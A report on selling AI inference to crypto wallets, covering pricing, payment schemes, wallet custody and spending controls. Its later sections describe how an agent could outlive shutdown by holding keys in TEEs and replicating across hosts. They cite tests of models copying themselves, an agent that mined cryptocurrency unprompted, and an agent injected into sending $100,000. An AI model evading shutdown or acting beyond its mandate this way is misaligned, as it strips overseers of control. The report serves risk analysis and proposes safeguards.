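The paper estimates that buyers could get between 35 and 3,213 times what they paid for, depending on the model. These estimates include requests that make the visible answer much longer. A seller who charges by the visible token would bill for the extra length, so the estimates apply mainly to flat prices. The paper's values for Θ range from 1.2 for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 14.3 for OpenAI's o3, and the corresponding compromise factors range from about 1.5 to 4. The Θ values come from published research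 because the team couldn't see the hidden tokens. The theorem assumes that the cheapest version of an answer needs almost no hidden reasoning. If every version needs a lot, the costs are closer together and the problem is smaller.

Flat prices are common, though. The June catalog contained up to 2,835 services that charge a fixed price, typically one cent, for work of varying cost. Such a seller can lose money even when buyers mean no harm. In collections of real conversations, 15% to 25% of ordinary prompts increased the hidden reasoning more than fivefold.

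A seller can avoid the theorem's result by charging for the hidden tokens, but the buyer then has to trust a count it can't check. *TrustedARI* (2026) proposes a cryptographic proof that the usage figures on the bill match the response the seller's system received. This would let a buyer check the bill without knowing or trusting the seller.

### What the proposed defense costs

Ling and colleagues built a defense with three parts. The first limits how many text tokens a session can use, including hidden ones, and sets a minimum price per token. The second raises the price of visible text to cover the hidden work it probably required. The third collects payment every 1,000 text tokens and stops the model if a payment fails, so the seller can lose at most one payment, which is a tenth of a cent in their setup.

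None of 500 attempts to cheat the system succeeded, though the true success rate could still be as high as 0.6%. The defense added 28 milliseconds to a typical one-second request, cut server throughput by 8.3% and increased gas use per settlement by 29.5%. The paper also reports a 47% cut in the seller's cost per reasoning request, but this depends on how the system prices hidden tokens and doesn't reduce the model's computation.

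The 28 milliseconds probably understates the delay for sellers who wait for each payment to settle before generating the next stretch of the answer. Settlement took a median of 1.1 seconds, so these sellers would interrupt the answer for about that long each time. The second part of the defense still bases the price on visible text. It makes the average price more accurate, but the theorem still applies to unusual requests.

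### What sellers can do instead

For a cheap call at a fixed price, the simplest solution is for the seller to withhold the answer until the payment settles. If the buyer doesn't pay, the seller loses only the cost of computing the answer. The buyer doesn't need an account, but gives up streaming and waits a second or two longer. This suits short answers, such as a label for a document.

Longer or more frequent work calls for one of three other arrangements. Each of them restores part of what an account does.

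Venice lets wallets prepay for inference. With prepayment, the seller no longer risks nonpayment and can deduct the exact cost of usage afterwards. But the seller has to keep a balance and a usage history for each wallet, and the buyer has to trust the seller to honor the remaining credit.

Locking funds in a contract, as x402's batch settlement does, reduces the need for trust. *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement* (Whiteside, Roscoe and colleagues, 2026) gives inference as one use. Solana's developers launched a similar system with Alibaba Cloud, and Solana's *1 million payments* describes inference as one of the uses most in demand. Sellers still have to keep records, and x402's documentation tells them to store each buyer's latest voucher somewhere that survives a restart.

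Locking the money in a contract doesn't guarantee an answer, because the contract tracks balances and can't check whether the model ran. A buyer who signs a payment before receiving the answer can still lose that payment. *A402* proposes to fix this with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor designed so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter it. The payment goes through only if the protected software has run the request and delivered the result. A prototype took about 350 milliseconds per request. Sellers would need to run their services on hardware that supports this, and both sides would have to trust its manufacturer.

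The third arrangement is a standing relationship. Ling and colleagues suggest that sellers could lock funds for unknown buyers and stream immediately to those with a good record. They present this only as an idea, because a buyer with a bad record can create a new wallet for free. Sellers would therefore have to treat every new wallet as a risk, although a good record is harder to replace.

A program can meet all three conditions without giving a name. It needs enough money to prepay or leave a deposit with each seller, and it has to keep using the same wallet for its good record to count. If it switched wallets to avoid being tracked, it would become an unknown buyer again.

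## Inference sold to a wallet instead of an account

A program with a funded wallet can buy inference on its own only if some seller will serve it without registering a customer. Plenty of services accept cryptocurrency for inference, but what they ask of the buyer varies:

- An account topped up with crypto. The buyer registers as usual, and cryptocurrency is just another way to add credit.
- A balance at a wallet address. The buyer prepays, and the seller keeps track of what each address has left.
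- Payment per call. The buyer pays for each answer and leaves no money with the seller.
- Bearer credits. The buyer gets a secret string worth a certain amount, and anyone who has the string can spend it.

An account topped up with crypto still has an account holder. The other arrangements don't need one.

### OpenRouter still needs an account holder

Qu and colleagues cited OpenRouter as evidence that agents can find willing sellers. OpenRouter is a gateway that gives developers access to many companies' models through one interface. It offers more than 400 models from over 80 providers, according to Stripe, which has agreed to buy it. Customers buy credit in advance, with a fee of 5% for crypto payments and 5.5% for card payments, according to The Defiant's *Stripe’s Reported $7 Billion OpenRouter Deal Buys Micropayments Without a Blockchain*.

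A program could once request a credit purchase through OpenRouter's API and get back the data for a blockchain transaction. The feature relied on Coinbase Commerce, a payment service for merchants, and OpenRouter removed it after Coinbase withdrew the underlying interfaces. According to OpenRouter's *Crypto API*, a program that makes this request now gets error 410, "Gone", and a message to buy credit on the website instead. The website still accepts crypto through a newer Coinbase service.

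OpenRouter's notice gives the web page as the only alternative. This counts against any claim that OpenRouter has moved to x402, which would have been an obvious replacement because it also came from Coinbase. Tempo's *Pay for AI models per request*, a directory of services that accept the rival protocol MPP, lists OpenRouter, but at an address on Tempo's website, so this looks like a gateway in front of OpenRouter and not a payment method that OpenRouter offers.

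That could change under Stripe, which helped create MPP. Casado (2026) reported the signed deal in August in *OpenRouter & Stripe*, but Stripe's announcement is about choosing models and controlling costs and doesn't mention crypto. For now, OpenRouter is weak evidence that inference is sold to wallets instead of accounts. Its customers need an account, and software can no longer add credit directly because a third company retired a product.

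### Venice keeps a balance for each wallet

Venice sells text, image and audio generation. Its customers can register and use an API key, or they can use a wallet. Venice's *X402 Top Up* and its guides describe how the wallet option works:

1. The program asks Venice how to pay. Venice replies with a 402 and offers payment in USDC on Base or Solana.
2. The program signs an x402 payment of at least $5. Once it settles, Venice adds the amount to a balance under the wallet's address.
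3. For each model call, the program signs a short login message with its private key.
4. Venice checks that the signature matches the address, runs the model and deducts the cost.

Each login message works once and expires after five minutes, so someone who intercepts an old one can't use it. The program signs the message on its own computer, which costs nothing. Only the top-up involves the blockchain, so a program can make thousands of calls after a single transfer.

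A wallet needs a balance at Venice of at least ten cents to make any call, however cheap. The minimum top-up is $5, so a program with nine cents left has to add at least that much before it can spend the nine cents. The standard x402 software refuses any payment above $1 by default, so a developer has to raise that limit before the program can top up.

Venice credits only payments made through its top-up process, so USDC sent directly to its address moves on the blockchain but doesn't add credit. Base warns in its documentation that top-ups are irreversible. A wallet alone doesn't give access to everything Venice sells, because video generation needs an API key and Venice reserves some models for subscribers.

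The inference itself can be very cheap. In Venice's example, a short question to a small model uses about 27 input tokens and 26 output tokens and costs roughly seven millionths of a dollar, so $5 would buy about 700,000 such questions. The model in that example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, isn't on Venice's current price list, but asking Mistral Small 3.2 the same question would cost about as much.

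That figure applies if the developer has turned off Venice's own instructions to the model, which add about 1,700 tokens to every call. With those included, the question to Mistral Small would cost about 19 times as much, though still only about a hundredth of a cent.

### Whether a wallet balance is an account

Venice tells developers that no account exists, which is true in that nobody registers, but in other ways the balance works much like an account. The program logs in, has credit and can read a history of its top-ups, charges and refunds, with each charge linked to the call that caused it. Venice keeps this history in its own ledger, not on the blockchain. After a top-up, the program holds a claim on Venice instead of the USDC.

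Venice can also refuse to serve a particular address. The owner would lose access to the remaining credit, but could create a new wallet for free and start again with $5. A customer cut off by OpenAI would at least have to register again and provide a card that OpenAI accepts.

The biggest difference from an OpenAI account is that a Venice balance isn't tied to a name. The wallet's owner pays in advance and can't run up a bill, so Venice doesn't need to know who they are. If the owner gives the private key to another person or program, the credit goes with it, and Venice sees the same address as before.

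A Venice balance is an account in the bookkeeping sense, with no account holder. Venice is therefore selling to a wallet instead of a customer account, but it still keeps records, so if a program uses one wallet for a year, Venice has a year of the program's purchases under one address.

### Paying for each call

Telnyx, a communications company that also hosts AI models, doesn't require buyers to keep a balance with it. It sells access to 22 open-weight models, whose developers have published the trained parameters for others to run. Telnyx says an agent needs only a wallet to pay for a model call, with no Telnyx account, API key or subscription.

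Some sellers avoid charging per call because the cost of a request is unpredictable. CheapestInference's *x402 Protocol* gives this as the reason the company sells subscriptions and credits instead.

Telnyx gets around this by quoting a price for each request. Under x402's "exact" scheme, the quote covers the input and the longest answer the program has asked for, with a minimum of 0.2 cents. This protects the seller, but the buyer pays for text that the model may never produce. The problem is worse with reasoning models, because Telnyx requires the program to allow for a minimum amount of output. Telnyx quotes 5.6 cents for a sample call containing only the word "hi" to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, because the program has to allow for 4,096 tokens of output.

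Telnyx also accepts "upto" payments, which avoid this overpayment. Fixed-price calls to Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro are limited to 12,000 input tokens. Longer calls must use "upto", with a ceiling that can reach 63 cents.

NanoGPT, another gateway, offers more ways to pay. Its *Accountless x402 API Payments* lists USDC on Base and Solana, bitcoin over Lightning, and Nano, a smaller cryptocurrency. A program must explicitly request a payment quote, or it gets the usual error for a missing API key. NanoGPT ties the quote to a fingerprint of the request, which prevents one model from being swapped for another, a problem Ling and colleagues found in x402.

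NanoGPT estimates the price of a text request, then adjusts it to match actual usage. It doesn't yet guarantee reliable streaming for buyers without accounts, so a program may have to wait for the complete answer.

Smaller gateways sell this way too. Agent402's *Chat completions (OpenAI-compatible)* advertises several companies' models starting at two cents a call, paid through x402 or MPP. The default model is OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. At Venice's price for that model, the short question in the earlier example would cost about 16 millionths of a dollar, so Agent402's minimum is more than a thousand times higher. The difference matters little for a single answer but a lot for an agent that makes hundreds of calls a day.

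### Credits for whoever has the secret

Routstr is a network of independently run servers that sell inference for ecash, using a system called Cashu. A service called a mint holds bitcoin and issues tokens against it. Each token is a string of characters, which the buyer sends to a Routstr server along with the request. Anyone who has the string can spend it, and the mint can't link the token it issued to the one that comes back, according to Cashu's *Routstr*.

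The people behind Routstr present the lack of registration as its main purpose. Foresight Institute's *Routstr* describes a market where any provider can sell inference and buyers need no signup, ID or credit card. The seller doesn't even see a lasting wallet address, so it can't build up the kind of buyer history that Venice has. But the buyer has to trust the mint to redeem its tokens, and a copied token works as well as the original until someone spends either one.

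An API key can also work as a bearer credit. Lightning Rod's *Agentic Payments (MPP)* describes how an agent can pay as little as $1 for a key with credit on it, without a person signing up. The agent then uses the key like any other, but Lightning Rod necessarily knows only that somebody paid for it.

| Arrangement | Example | What the seller keeps track of | What the buyer can lose if the seller cuts it off |
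|---|---|---|---|
| Account topped up with crypto | OpenRouter | A registered customer and the remaining credit | The remaining credit |
| Balance at a wallet address | Venice | An address, its balance and each charge | The remaining credit |
| Payment per call | Telnyx | Individual payments | The price of one call |
| Bearer credits: ecash | Routstr | Tokens it has received | The tokens already sent |
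| Bearer credits: prepaid API key | Lightning Rod | A key and its remaining credit | The remaining credit |

### What a day of inference costs

An agent uses far more text than a person asking a short question, because it usually sends the model its instructions and a record of its work so far at every step. Agents vary so much that any daily total has to be an assumption. If an agent makes 500 calls a day, or about one every three minutes, and each call sends 20,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, it uses 10 million input tokens and 500,000 output tokens a day.

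Much of that input is the same text again. Venice charges a lower rate for input that it already has in a cache, a temporary store. If 80% of the agent's input comes from the cache, a day on GLM 5.3 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, costs:

(2 × $0.15) + (8 × $0.03) + (0.5 × $0.50) = $0.79

The three terms are new input, cached input and output, in millions of tokens. The table compares this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger open-weight model, and with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's cached figure includes the extra charge for adding new input to the cache.

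| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | One day without caching | One day with 80% of input cached | How long $5 lasts with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | $0.15 / $0.50 | $1.75 | $0.79 | About 6 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 / $10 | $25.00 | $10.60 | About 11 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $100.00 | $41.60 | Under 3 hours |

Over 30 days with caching, the agent would spend about $24 on GLM 5.3 Flash and about $1,250 on Fable 5.2. A small donation could keep it running on GLM for months, but it would need a sizable income to run on Fable. An agent could also use the cheaper model for most steps and pay for the more expensive one only when it gets stuck.

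The agent's costs also depend on how the seller charges. At the cheap model's prices, the average call costs about 0.16 cents. Telnyx's minimum of 0.2 cents for a fixed-price call would bring the day's total to at least $1, and Agent402's two-cent minimum would bring it to at least $10. Prepaying suits this agent better if it can spare $5 at a time.

### The customer behind the gateway

OpenAI and Anthropic sell through registered accounts, but buyers can use a crypto wallet to access their models through several gateways. Circle's *BlockRun* describes one, BlockRun, that sells ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for USDC on Base. BlockRun's software documentation lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Venice's price list includes Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

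These models are closed, meaning their makers don't publish the trained parameters, so a gateway can't run them without the maker's cooperation. It has to buy the inference from the maker, or from another company with access, and resell it.

To run o402, an open-source program for such a gateway, the operator enters the addresses where buyers should send their money and API keys for the companies that supply the models. Buyers don't need a key because the gateway uses the operator's. That key belongs to a registered account, and under terms like OpenAI's, the account holder is responsible for what other people do through the gateway.

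Several resellers can stand between the agent and the model. *Building pay-per-intelligence for AI agents*, by Jones and Shriyan, describes an agent that pays Ampersend, a service that picks a suitable model for each task. Ampersend then pays an upstream provider such as BlockRun. Both payments are in USDC on Base, and the agent sees only one purchase. If the chosen model is Claude, someone further along the chain still has to be a customer of Anthropic or of a cloud company that offers Claude.

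The model's maker may not know which wallet a request came from. But it can suspend the gateway, and every buyer using it then loses access to the model at once. This gives the gateway a reason to keep out buyers who could get it suspended. An agent can partly protect itself by using several gateways, as long as the maker doesn't cut them all off.

Google has come closest to selling a closed model to wallets. In May 2026 the Solana Foundation (2026) launched Pay.sh with Google Cloud. It sells Gemini and other Google services to agents with a Solana wallet, without requiring a Google account. Requests still pass through a gateway between the agent and Google's systems, as The Block's *Google Cloud, Solana Foundation roll out new pay-as-you-go system for AI agents* also reports. The gateway applies rate limits and access controls, and providers receive ordinary currency. Google has publicly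 approved of the arrangement, so it is less likely to treat these buyers as breaching its terms.

Tempo's directory lists OpenAI and Anthropic as providers that agents can pay per request, but both listings point to Tempo's own website. The listings for DeepSeek and Mistral point to a service called Locus. These listings are evidence that gateways accept wallets, not that OpenAI or Anthropic do.

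### AWS helps agents pay other sellers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) supports x402 as a way for agents to pay outside sellers. AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) describes AgentCore Payments, which connects a developer's agent to a wallet from Coinbase or Stripe and handles the payment when a seller returns a 402. At launch, it gave agents a catalog of more than 10,000 paid services. The document does not describe an offer to sell inference to wallets through Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to many companies' models.

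The service has since added MPP and x402's "upto" scheme, which AWS presents as a way to pay for inference by usage. But in the example in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*, an AI product called Incarna pays BlockRun for each model call, and AWS supplies the payment software.

The buyer's side also relies on accounts. AWS tells developers to deploy the payment service in their own AWS account. AWS's *Fund the wallet and grant agent permissions* explains that a user then has to fund the wallet and give the agent permission to spend, which the user can later revoke. The agent may buy from a seller that has no record of it, but AWS knows which developer is running the payment service.

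Amazon has also brought x402 to CloudFront and WAF, its services for delivering and protecting websites, according to BanklessTimes' *Coinbase and AWS Integrate x402 to Let AI Agents Pay With Crypto* (2026). This lets AWS customers charge visiting agents. AWS does not say in any of these announcements that a buyer with only a wallet can buy access to Bedrock's models.

### Open-weight models have no maker to refuse

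A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't need an account with the model's developer. For example, Telnyx can sell Kimi K3.1 Pro to a wallet without sending the request to Moonshot, the model's developer, so Moonshot can't stop the sale by canceling an API key. However, some of the voices in Telnyx's audio service come from Microsoft's Azure and from AWS, which could withdraw them.

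Some model developers sell their own open-weight models this way. The Stellar Development Foundation reports that Nous Research uses x402 to bill for each call to its Hermes 4 model. On Routstr, according to OpenSats' *Routstr*, a server's operator may be selling its own computing power or access to another company's models. A purchase there can therefore still depend on someone's account, even though the buyer has none.

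A company that hosts open-weight models needs hardware, electricity and usually a data center, and it can turn buyers away for its own reasons. But no single company controls the supply. Telnyx and Venice both sell Kimi K3.1 Pro to wallets, so a program that one refuses can buy the same model from the other.

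## What it means for software to hold its own funds

Telnyx and Venice sell inference to any wallet that pays, whoever controls it. When people say that an AI agent has its own money, they may mean any of three things:

- The agent can spend the money.
- Nobody else can spend it.
- The agent legally owns it.

A blockchain determines who can spend funds, but not who legally owns them. It accepts any transfer with a valid signature, so a thief who copies a private key can spend someone else's funds, and a dead developer's heirs may own funds they can't spend.

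The second is much harder to establish. Copying a key leaves no trace on the ledger, so a wallet that only a program can use looks the same as one whose developer kept a copy.

The third is legal. PYMNTS's *Crypto Wallets Just Got Rebuilt for a World Run by AI* points out that a bank account starts with an identified owner, while a crypto wallet is a key pair that exists whether or not it has a named owner. But the law generally recognizes only people and organizations as owners, so money in an agent's wallet would normally belong to whoever deployed or funded the agent, even if only the program could move it.

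Most products sold as agent wallets offer just the first of the three, and only within limits that a person sets.

### Wallets that a company manages

Coinbase launched Agentic Wallets in February 2026. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) presents them as a way for agents to hold and manage money independently, but the agent never gets the private key. According to Coinbase, the agent signs in with a code sent by email and then asks Coinbase's systems to pay. The user can limit the size of each payment and the total for a session. Coinbase checks every transfer against US sanctions lists and can block it before it reaches the blockchain.

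Coinbase calls these wallets non-custodial, meaning that the user, not Coinbase, controls the money. The claim rests on a trusted execution environment (TEE), the kind of protected processor that *A402* proposed for inference sellers. According to Coinbase's *Security*, the company generates keys and signs transactions inside a TEE that even its administrators can't log in to. If that is right, Coinbase can't spend the money, but it can still stop a payment. Coinbase lets users of its non-custodial wallets export their keys, which should then work in other software without Coinbase's limits or checks.

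Developers who run wallets from their own servers use a credential called a Wallet Secret. Coinbase explains that the TEE accepts requests that carry it, so a stolen secret is nearly as dangerous as a stolen private key. But the developer can replace the secret, and Coinbase says the old one then stops working immediately, whereas a private key works for as long as its address holds money.

Amazon's AgentCore Payments adds another layer of permissions. AWS previewed the service in May 2026 and made it generally available on August 18, according to NCFA, a Canadian fintech association. The user's permission for the agent to spend lasts between 7 and 90 days with a Coinbase wallet. With Privy, Stripe's wallet service, it lasts until the user revokes it, according to AWS. Each payment session also has a budget and an expiry time, and AWS refuses further payments once the session reaches either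 limit.

Suppose the developer who died in the earlier example had used this service. With a Coinbase wallet, her program would have stopped buying inference within 90 days. With Privy, the permission would have remained valid after her death, but the program would still have needed a new session each time one ended.

AWS says it has no custody or control of the wallets and leaves the developer responsible for any disputes. However, AgentCore stores the developer's wallet secrets, and Coinbase's TEE and many of these agents run on AWS hardware. AWS therefore has several ways to stop an agent from spending its money, though it may have no way to take that money.

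Cloudflare has announced a similar product. Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* describes an Account Wallet for a person and Virtual Wallets for that person's agents. An agent uses its Virtual Wallet through an API key, and the owner sets an allowance, a maximum payment and a list of permitted sellers. In Papper's example, an employer gives each employee $100 a week for inference, and anyone who reaches the limit has to ask a person for more.

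According to Cloudflare, customers could only reserve a name for a wallet as of August 19, 2026. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* that Cloudflare's companion service for sellers entered a closed test in the US in September, with wide release planned by early 2027.

InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) points out that Cloudflare's controls apply to single payments, not to sequences of them. This matters for inference because agents buy it in thousands of small calls. An agent stuck in a loop could keep buying the same useless one-cent answer, and every payment would pass until the allowance ran out.

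Circle instead splits the private key into two shares. A signature requires both, and the agent sees neither. Circle says it can't move funds without the user's authorization. The user also can't sign without Circle's share.

### An owner key and an agent key

Coinbase and AWS enforce spending limits in their own software. Crossmint, another wallet company, enforces them through a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that controls the money. Crossmint's *How to Add Payments to Your AI Agent (Cards, Stablecoins, Wallets)* (2026) describes a wallet with two keys. The agent's key signs everyday payments from inside a TEE. The owner can use the other key to limit each payment, the daily total and the permitted recipients, and to freeze the wallet, recover the money or revoke the agent's key.

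Someone who steals the agent's key still has to obey the contract. If the owner has set a spending limit of $5 a day and allowed payments only to Venice, the thief can do little except buy Venice credit within that limit.

The agent's key needs no approval for routine payments, so it should still work if the owner disappears. Nobody could then raise the limits or freeze the wallet, and a program with a steady income could keep buying inference for years under the same rules.

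### A private key in a file

In the simplest arrangement, the developer saves a private key in a file on the computer where the agent runs, and the agent signs with it directly, without a wallet company. Erik Reppel of Coinbase told HODL FM that most agents with wallets work this way. Coinbase sells the alternative, so Reppel has an interest in saying so, but a file is certainly the easiest option to set up.

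Here the agent can spend without asking for approval, but so can anyone else who can read the file, which may include the developer, the hosting company and an intruder. Nobody can revoke the key or cap what is spent with it. An owner who suspects the key has been stolen can only try to move the money to a new wallet before the thief takes it.

A wallet without limits also exposes its owner to the agent's mistakes. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Bill Marino and Ari Juels cite an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which was supposed to send a $100 tip but sent tokens worth $450,000. In another case, an attacker fed a malicious command to an agent called AIxbt, which sent the attacker about $100,000 in ether. Neither loss required anyone to steal a key, and a limit on each payment would have greatly reduced both.

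### A key that only the program has

To make an agent the only party able to spend its money, the developer has to give up access and be able to prove it. This is possible, up to a point, if the agent's own code runs in a TEE:

1. The developer loads the code into the TEE, which isolates it from the rest of the machine.
2. The code generates a private key inside the TEE and gives out only the matching address.
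3. The processor computes a hash of the code, which would be different if anyone had altered it, and signs a report that links the hash to the address. This is called remote attestation.
4. An outsider checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hash matches the published code.
5. The outsider reads the code to find out whether any command could export the key or let someone else direct the payments.

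If all of these checks pass, the outsider has good evidence that this code created the key and that nobody else has a copy. Who can use the key depends on the code the TEE runs. Coinbase's wallets also protect keys in a TEE, but their code signs for anyone who presents the right credentials.

The last step fails if the code is private. Allen and colleagues explain in their survey of AI and crypto that an agent running private code can prove that the code ran correctly but not that it is safe. A possible solution is to have a language model inspect the code inside a TEE and publish its verdict with the hash. They leave open how well this would work against code written to fool the model.

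Publishing the code does not end its author's influence over the funds. If the code accepts updates, the author can replace it with a version that sends the money elsewhere. Even an honest author can make a mistake that exposes the key.

The outsider relies on the chip maker's word that the chip is genuine. Allen and colleagues say that the technology doesn't prevent a manufacturer from working with a spy agency to approve a fake TEE. That wouldn't necessarily expose a key in a TEE that was already running, but it could persuade people to trust a TEE that was never protected.

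The security of the funds also depends on the company that operates the machine. Makers of server chips gave up some protection against physical attacks so that TEEs could handle large amounts of memory, and researchers have since shown that a person with access to the hardware can exploit this. Other attacks need only software. One of them, the ÆPIC Leak, let attackers extract secrets and forge attestations.

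A TEE keeps its contents secret, but the operator can still turn the machine off. If that happens and the code has left no encrypted backup, the key is lost and the money stays at its address permanently. The developer has no copy of the key, so they can neither steal the money nor recover it.

An agent that buys inference has another weakness, because attestation covers its own code but not the model it consults. If the model decides what to pay for, a seller that tampers with the answers can influence how the agent spends its money without access to the key. The agent can reduce this risk by buying from a seller that runs its models in TEEs. Venice is one such seller, according to Allen and colleagues. Running in a TEE slows a small model by under 7% and a larger one by close to zero.

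The last arrangements in the table leave people with the least power to stop the agent or correct a mistake.

| Arrangement | Who can cap spending | Who can revoke the agent's access | Who can recover the money | Who can copy the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase Agentic Wallets | The user, through Coinbase | The user; Coinbase can also block payments | The user | The user, where Coinbase allows export |
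| AWS AgentCore Payments | The developer, for each session | The user | The user | Depends on the wallet provider |
| Cloudflare Wallets, as announced | The Account Wallet's owner | The owner | The owner | The agent has only an API key, which anyone who sees it can copy |
| Owner key and agent key | The owner | The owner | The owner | Nobody, if the TEE is secure |
| Key in the agent's files | Nobody | Nobody | Anyone with a copy of the key | Anyone who can read the file |
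| Key generated in the agent's own TEE | Nobody, unless the code allows it | Nobody, unless the code allows it | Nobody, unless the code allows it | Nobody, if the TEE is secure |

### Automated payment and independence

When it announced Agentic Wallets, Coinbase promised to give agents "the power of autonomy". Allen and colleagues list this idea among common misconceptions and distinguish two kinds of autonomy. An agent has *intelligence autonomy* if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules. It has *execution autonomy* if nobody can tamper with it or shut it down.

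A wallet does not make a model more capable or its server harder to switch off. Some argue that it only automates payment, which banks and card companies can also do.

A blockchain processes an agent's transfer the same way as anyone else's, and it is hard for any one party to keep a valid transfer off the ledger. This would help an agent that no bank would take as a customer, although a stablecoin's issuer can still freeze the agent's tokens.

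The objection clearly applies to Coinbase's and Amazon's products, where a user can end the agent's spending with a few clicks. It is less conclusive for an agent whose code and key are both in a TEE. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025), a study of the Spore.fun experiment with such agents, argues that a TEE gives them genuine autonomy. Its answer to the off switch is markets where many independent owners rent out computers for cryptocurrency. If an agent can move from one owner's machine to another's, no single owner can shut it down for good.

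### Whether the agent has somewhere to run

Hosting should be easier for an agent to buy than inference. The inference seller provides the expensive hardware, so the agent's own program needs only a small server, and many more companies can supply one than can run a large model.

Surviving a shutdown is harder. Once an agent is switched off, it can't rent another machine, however much money it has. It needs a second copy already running elsewhere, or a person or service that will restart it. The copy that takes over also needs the private key. If the key was in a TEE, the code must have passed it securely to another TEE before the shutdown.

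Allen and colleagues cite tests of whether AI models can arrange this themselves. In one, models made a working copy of themselves on the same machine. In another, they completed many of the steps needed to spread to outside servers, such as renting a machine from a cloud provider, but couldn't finish. Identity checks were a particular problem. These results are weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. But a more capable agent still has no identity documents, so identity checks may remain an obstacle where hosts enforce them.

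An agent might not need this ability, because a developer could rent servers from three companies in advance, put a copy of the agent on each, and write code to share the key between them.

An agent with one host can run only as long as that host allows it. If it has several, it can survive the loss of any one of them, provided somebody has prepared the copies and the agent can keep paying. Allen and colleagues call agents that nobody can shut down *unstoppable autonomous agents*, and treat finding ways to detect and stop them as an open research problem. They dispute that a wallet is enough to make software independent, but not that software could become independent.

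### New routes to harm

Juels, one of the survey's two editors, makes a more worrying case with Marino. Marino and Juels argue that agents with cryptocurrency can cause harm in ways that agents with ordinary money can't. They base this on four properties of blockchains:

- *Sovereignty*: no bank or government controls the ledger, so it is hard for anyone to halt a transfer.
- *Immutability*: nobody can reverse a completed transfer, and nobody can usually change or delete a smart contract.
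- *Pseudonymity*: addresses have no names attached.
- *Trustless transactions*: a smart contract can pay automatically when its conditions are met, so strangers can do business without trusting each other.

Their main example is an agent whose owner tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings in any way it likes. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The first two properties make the scheme very hard to stop or undo, a route to harm that Marino and Juels call *autonomy*. Pseudonymity makes it hard to trace the scheme to the agent, or even to tell that an agent was responsible, which they call *anonymity*. The third route, *automaticity*, comes from guaranteed payment, which could help the agent recruit people and suppliers who would otherwise want to know whom they were dealing with.

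This is compatible with the survey's point about the off switch. Whoever runs the server can shut down the agent, but the contract stays on the blockchain and can keep taking people's money.

The argument applies less strongly to an agent that only buys inference. A basic x402 payment is a single transfer of a stablecoin that the issuer can freeze, and it leaves no contract behind that could keep causing harm. But the payment is still final, and the seller doesn't learn who made it. Marino and Juels also worry about harmless-looking activity that builds up an agent's resources, and buying inference could be an example.

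They propose four kinds of remedy:

- Developers should test agents before release for harmful uses of cryptocurrency, and for the ability to start using it without being given access.
- Wallets and contracts for agents could have spending limits, a second signature from a person, reversible transfers or a kill switch.
- Exchanges and wallet companies could monitor known agent wallets and look for signs of agents elsewhere.
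- Platforms that control funds could require proof of a person's approval for unusual payments.

Allen and colleagues add circuit breakers, which would suspend an agent's permissions if it suddenly started spending much faster than usual. They prefer limits like these to reputation scores, because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done damage.

Limits built into a wallet work only if the agent has to use that wallet. Any program can generate a new key pair, and an agent with permission to send money to any address could move its funds to a wallet with no limits. A list of permitted recipients, like the one in Crossmint's contract, would prevent that transfer, but it wouldn't help with income that the agent receives directly at a new address. Marino and Juels want developers to test all agents, not just those that come with a wallet, because agents may obtain cryptocurrency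 on their own. They mention an agent at Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency without being told to.

Their second remedy would restrict only agents, since ordinary cryptocurrency users would resent being restricted. But they also argue that pseudonymity makes agents hard to tell apart from people, so the restrictions would mostly affect agents whose developers had already identified them as agents.

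Marino and Juels accept that blockchains are less sovereign and less anonymous in practice than in theory. Exchanges can identify their customers, stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, and the public ledger gives investigators a permanent record. They say these gaps make the dangers milder, and many of their proposed defenses rely on these gaps.

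## Whether an agent can earn what its inference costs

A wallet lets an agent accept money from anyone. The money can come from gifts, a sponsor's regular payments, earnings from work, or speculators who buy a crypto token that the agent has issued. Income from the token depends on traders' hopes that its price will rise, so, like a gift, it doesn't make the agent self-funding.

A chatbot called Truth Terminal has attracted money from a backer and speculators, though not as payment for work. Andy Ayrey, an AI researcher, created it as performance art and let it run an account on the social network X. According to Hu and Rong, it asked for and received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and a joke token associated with it, GOAT, later reached a peak value of $1 billion.

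### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels by how much they still need from people:

- Level 1: a sponsor supplies the accounts, the computing and the money. The sponsor can stop the agent by ending the process or revoking its credentials.
- Level 2: the agent controls its own funds and meets the break-even condition, with expected revenue at least equal to its costs. It still depends on one host.
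- Level 3: the agent can start copies of itself on other machines and pass them its keys and memory. The line of copies survives if new ones start faster than anyone shuts them down, which the paper writes as λ_spawn > λ_takedown.
- Level 4: the agent can also change its own strategy, tools and code when conditions change, and test each change before relying on it.

An agent at level 2 can already buy inference without a sponsor. The higher levels make the agent harder to stop, but they cost money because every copy needs a server and its own inference.

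In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) tested what happens when servers copy themselves before they earn income. They designed a fleet of rented servers that share freely licensed videos and pay their own rent in bitcoin. The servers follow fixed rules and don't use a language model. Every 12 hours, the rules determine whether each server extends its lease, pays for a new server or, if its lease has nearly run out, sends its remaining money to the richest server it can find.

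The two researchers ran the code against replicas of the Bitcoin network and a hosting company. With €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With simulated income, it kept 40 to 80 servers running for most of a 510-day test. Because the income was simulated, the second test shows that software can manage a budget but doesn't show that anyone would pay for the service.

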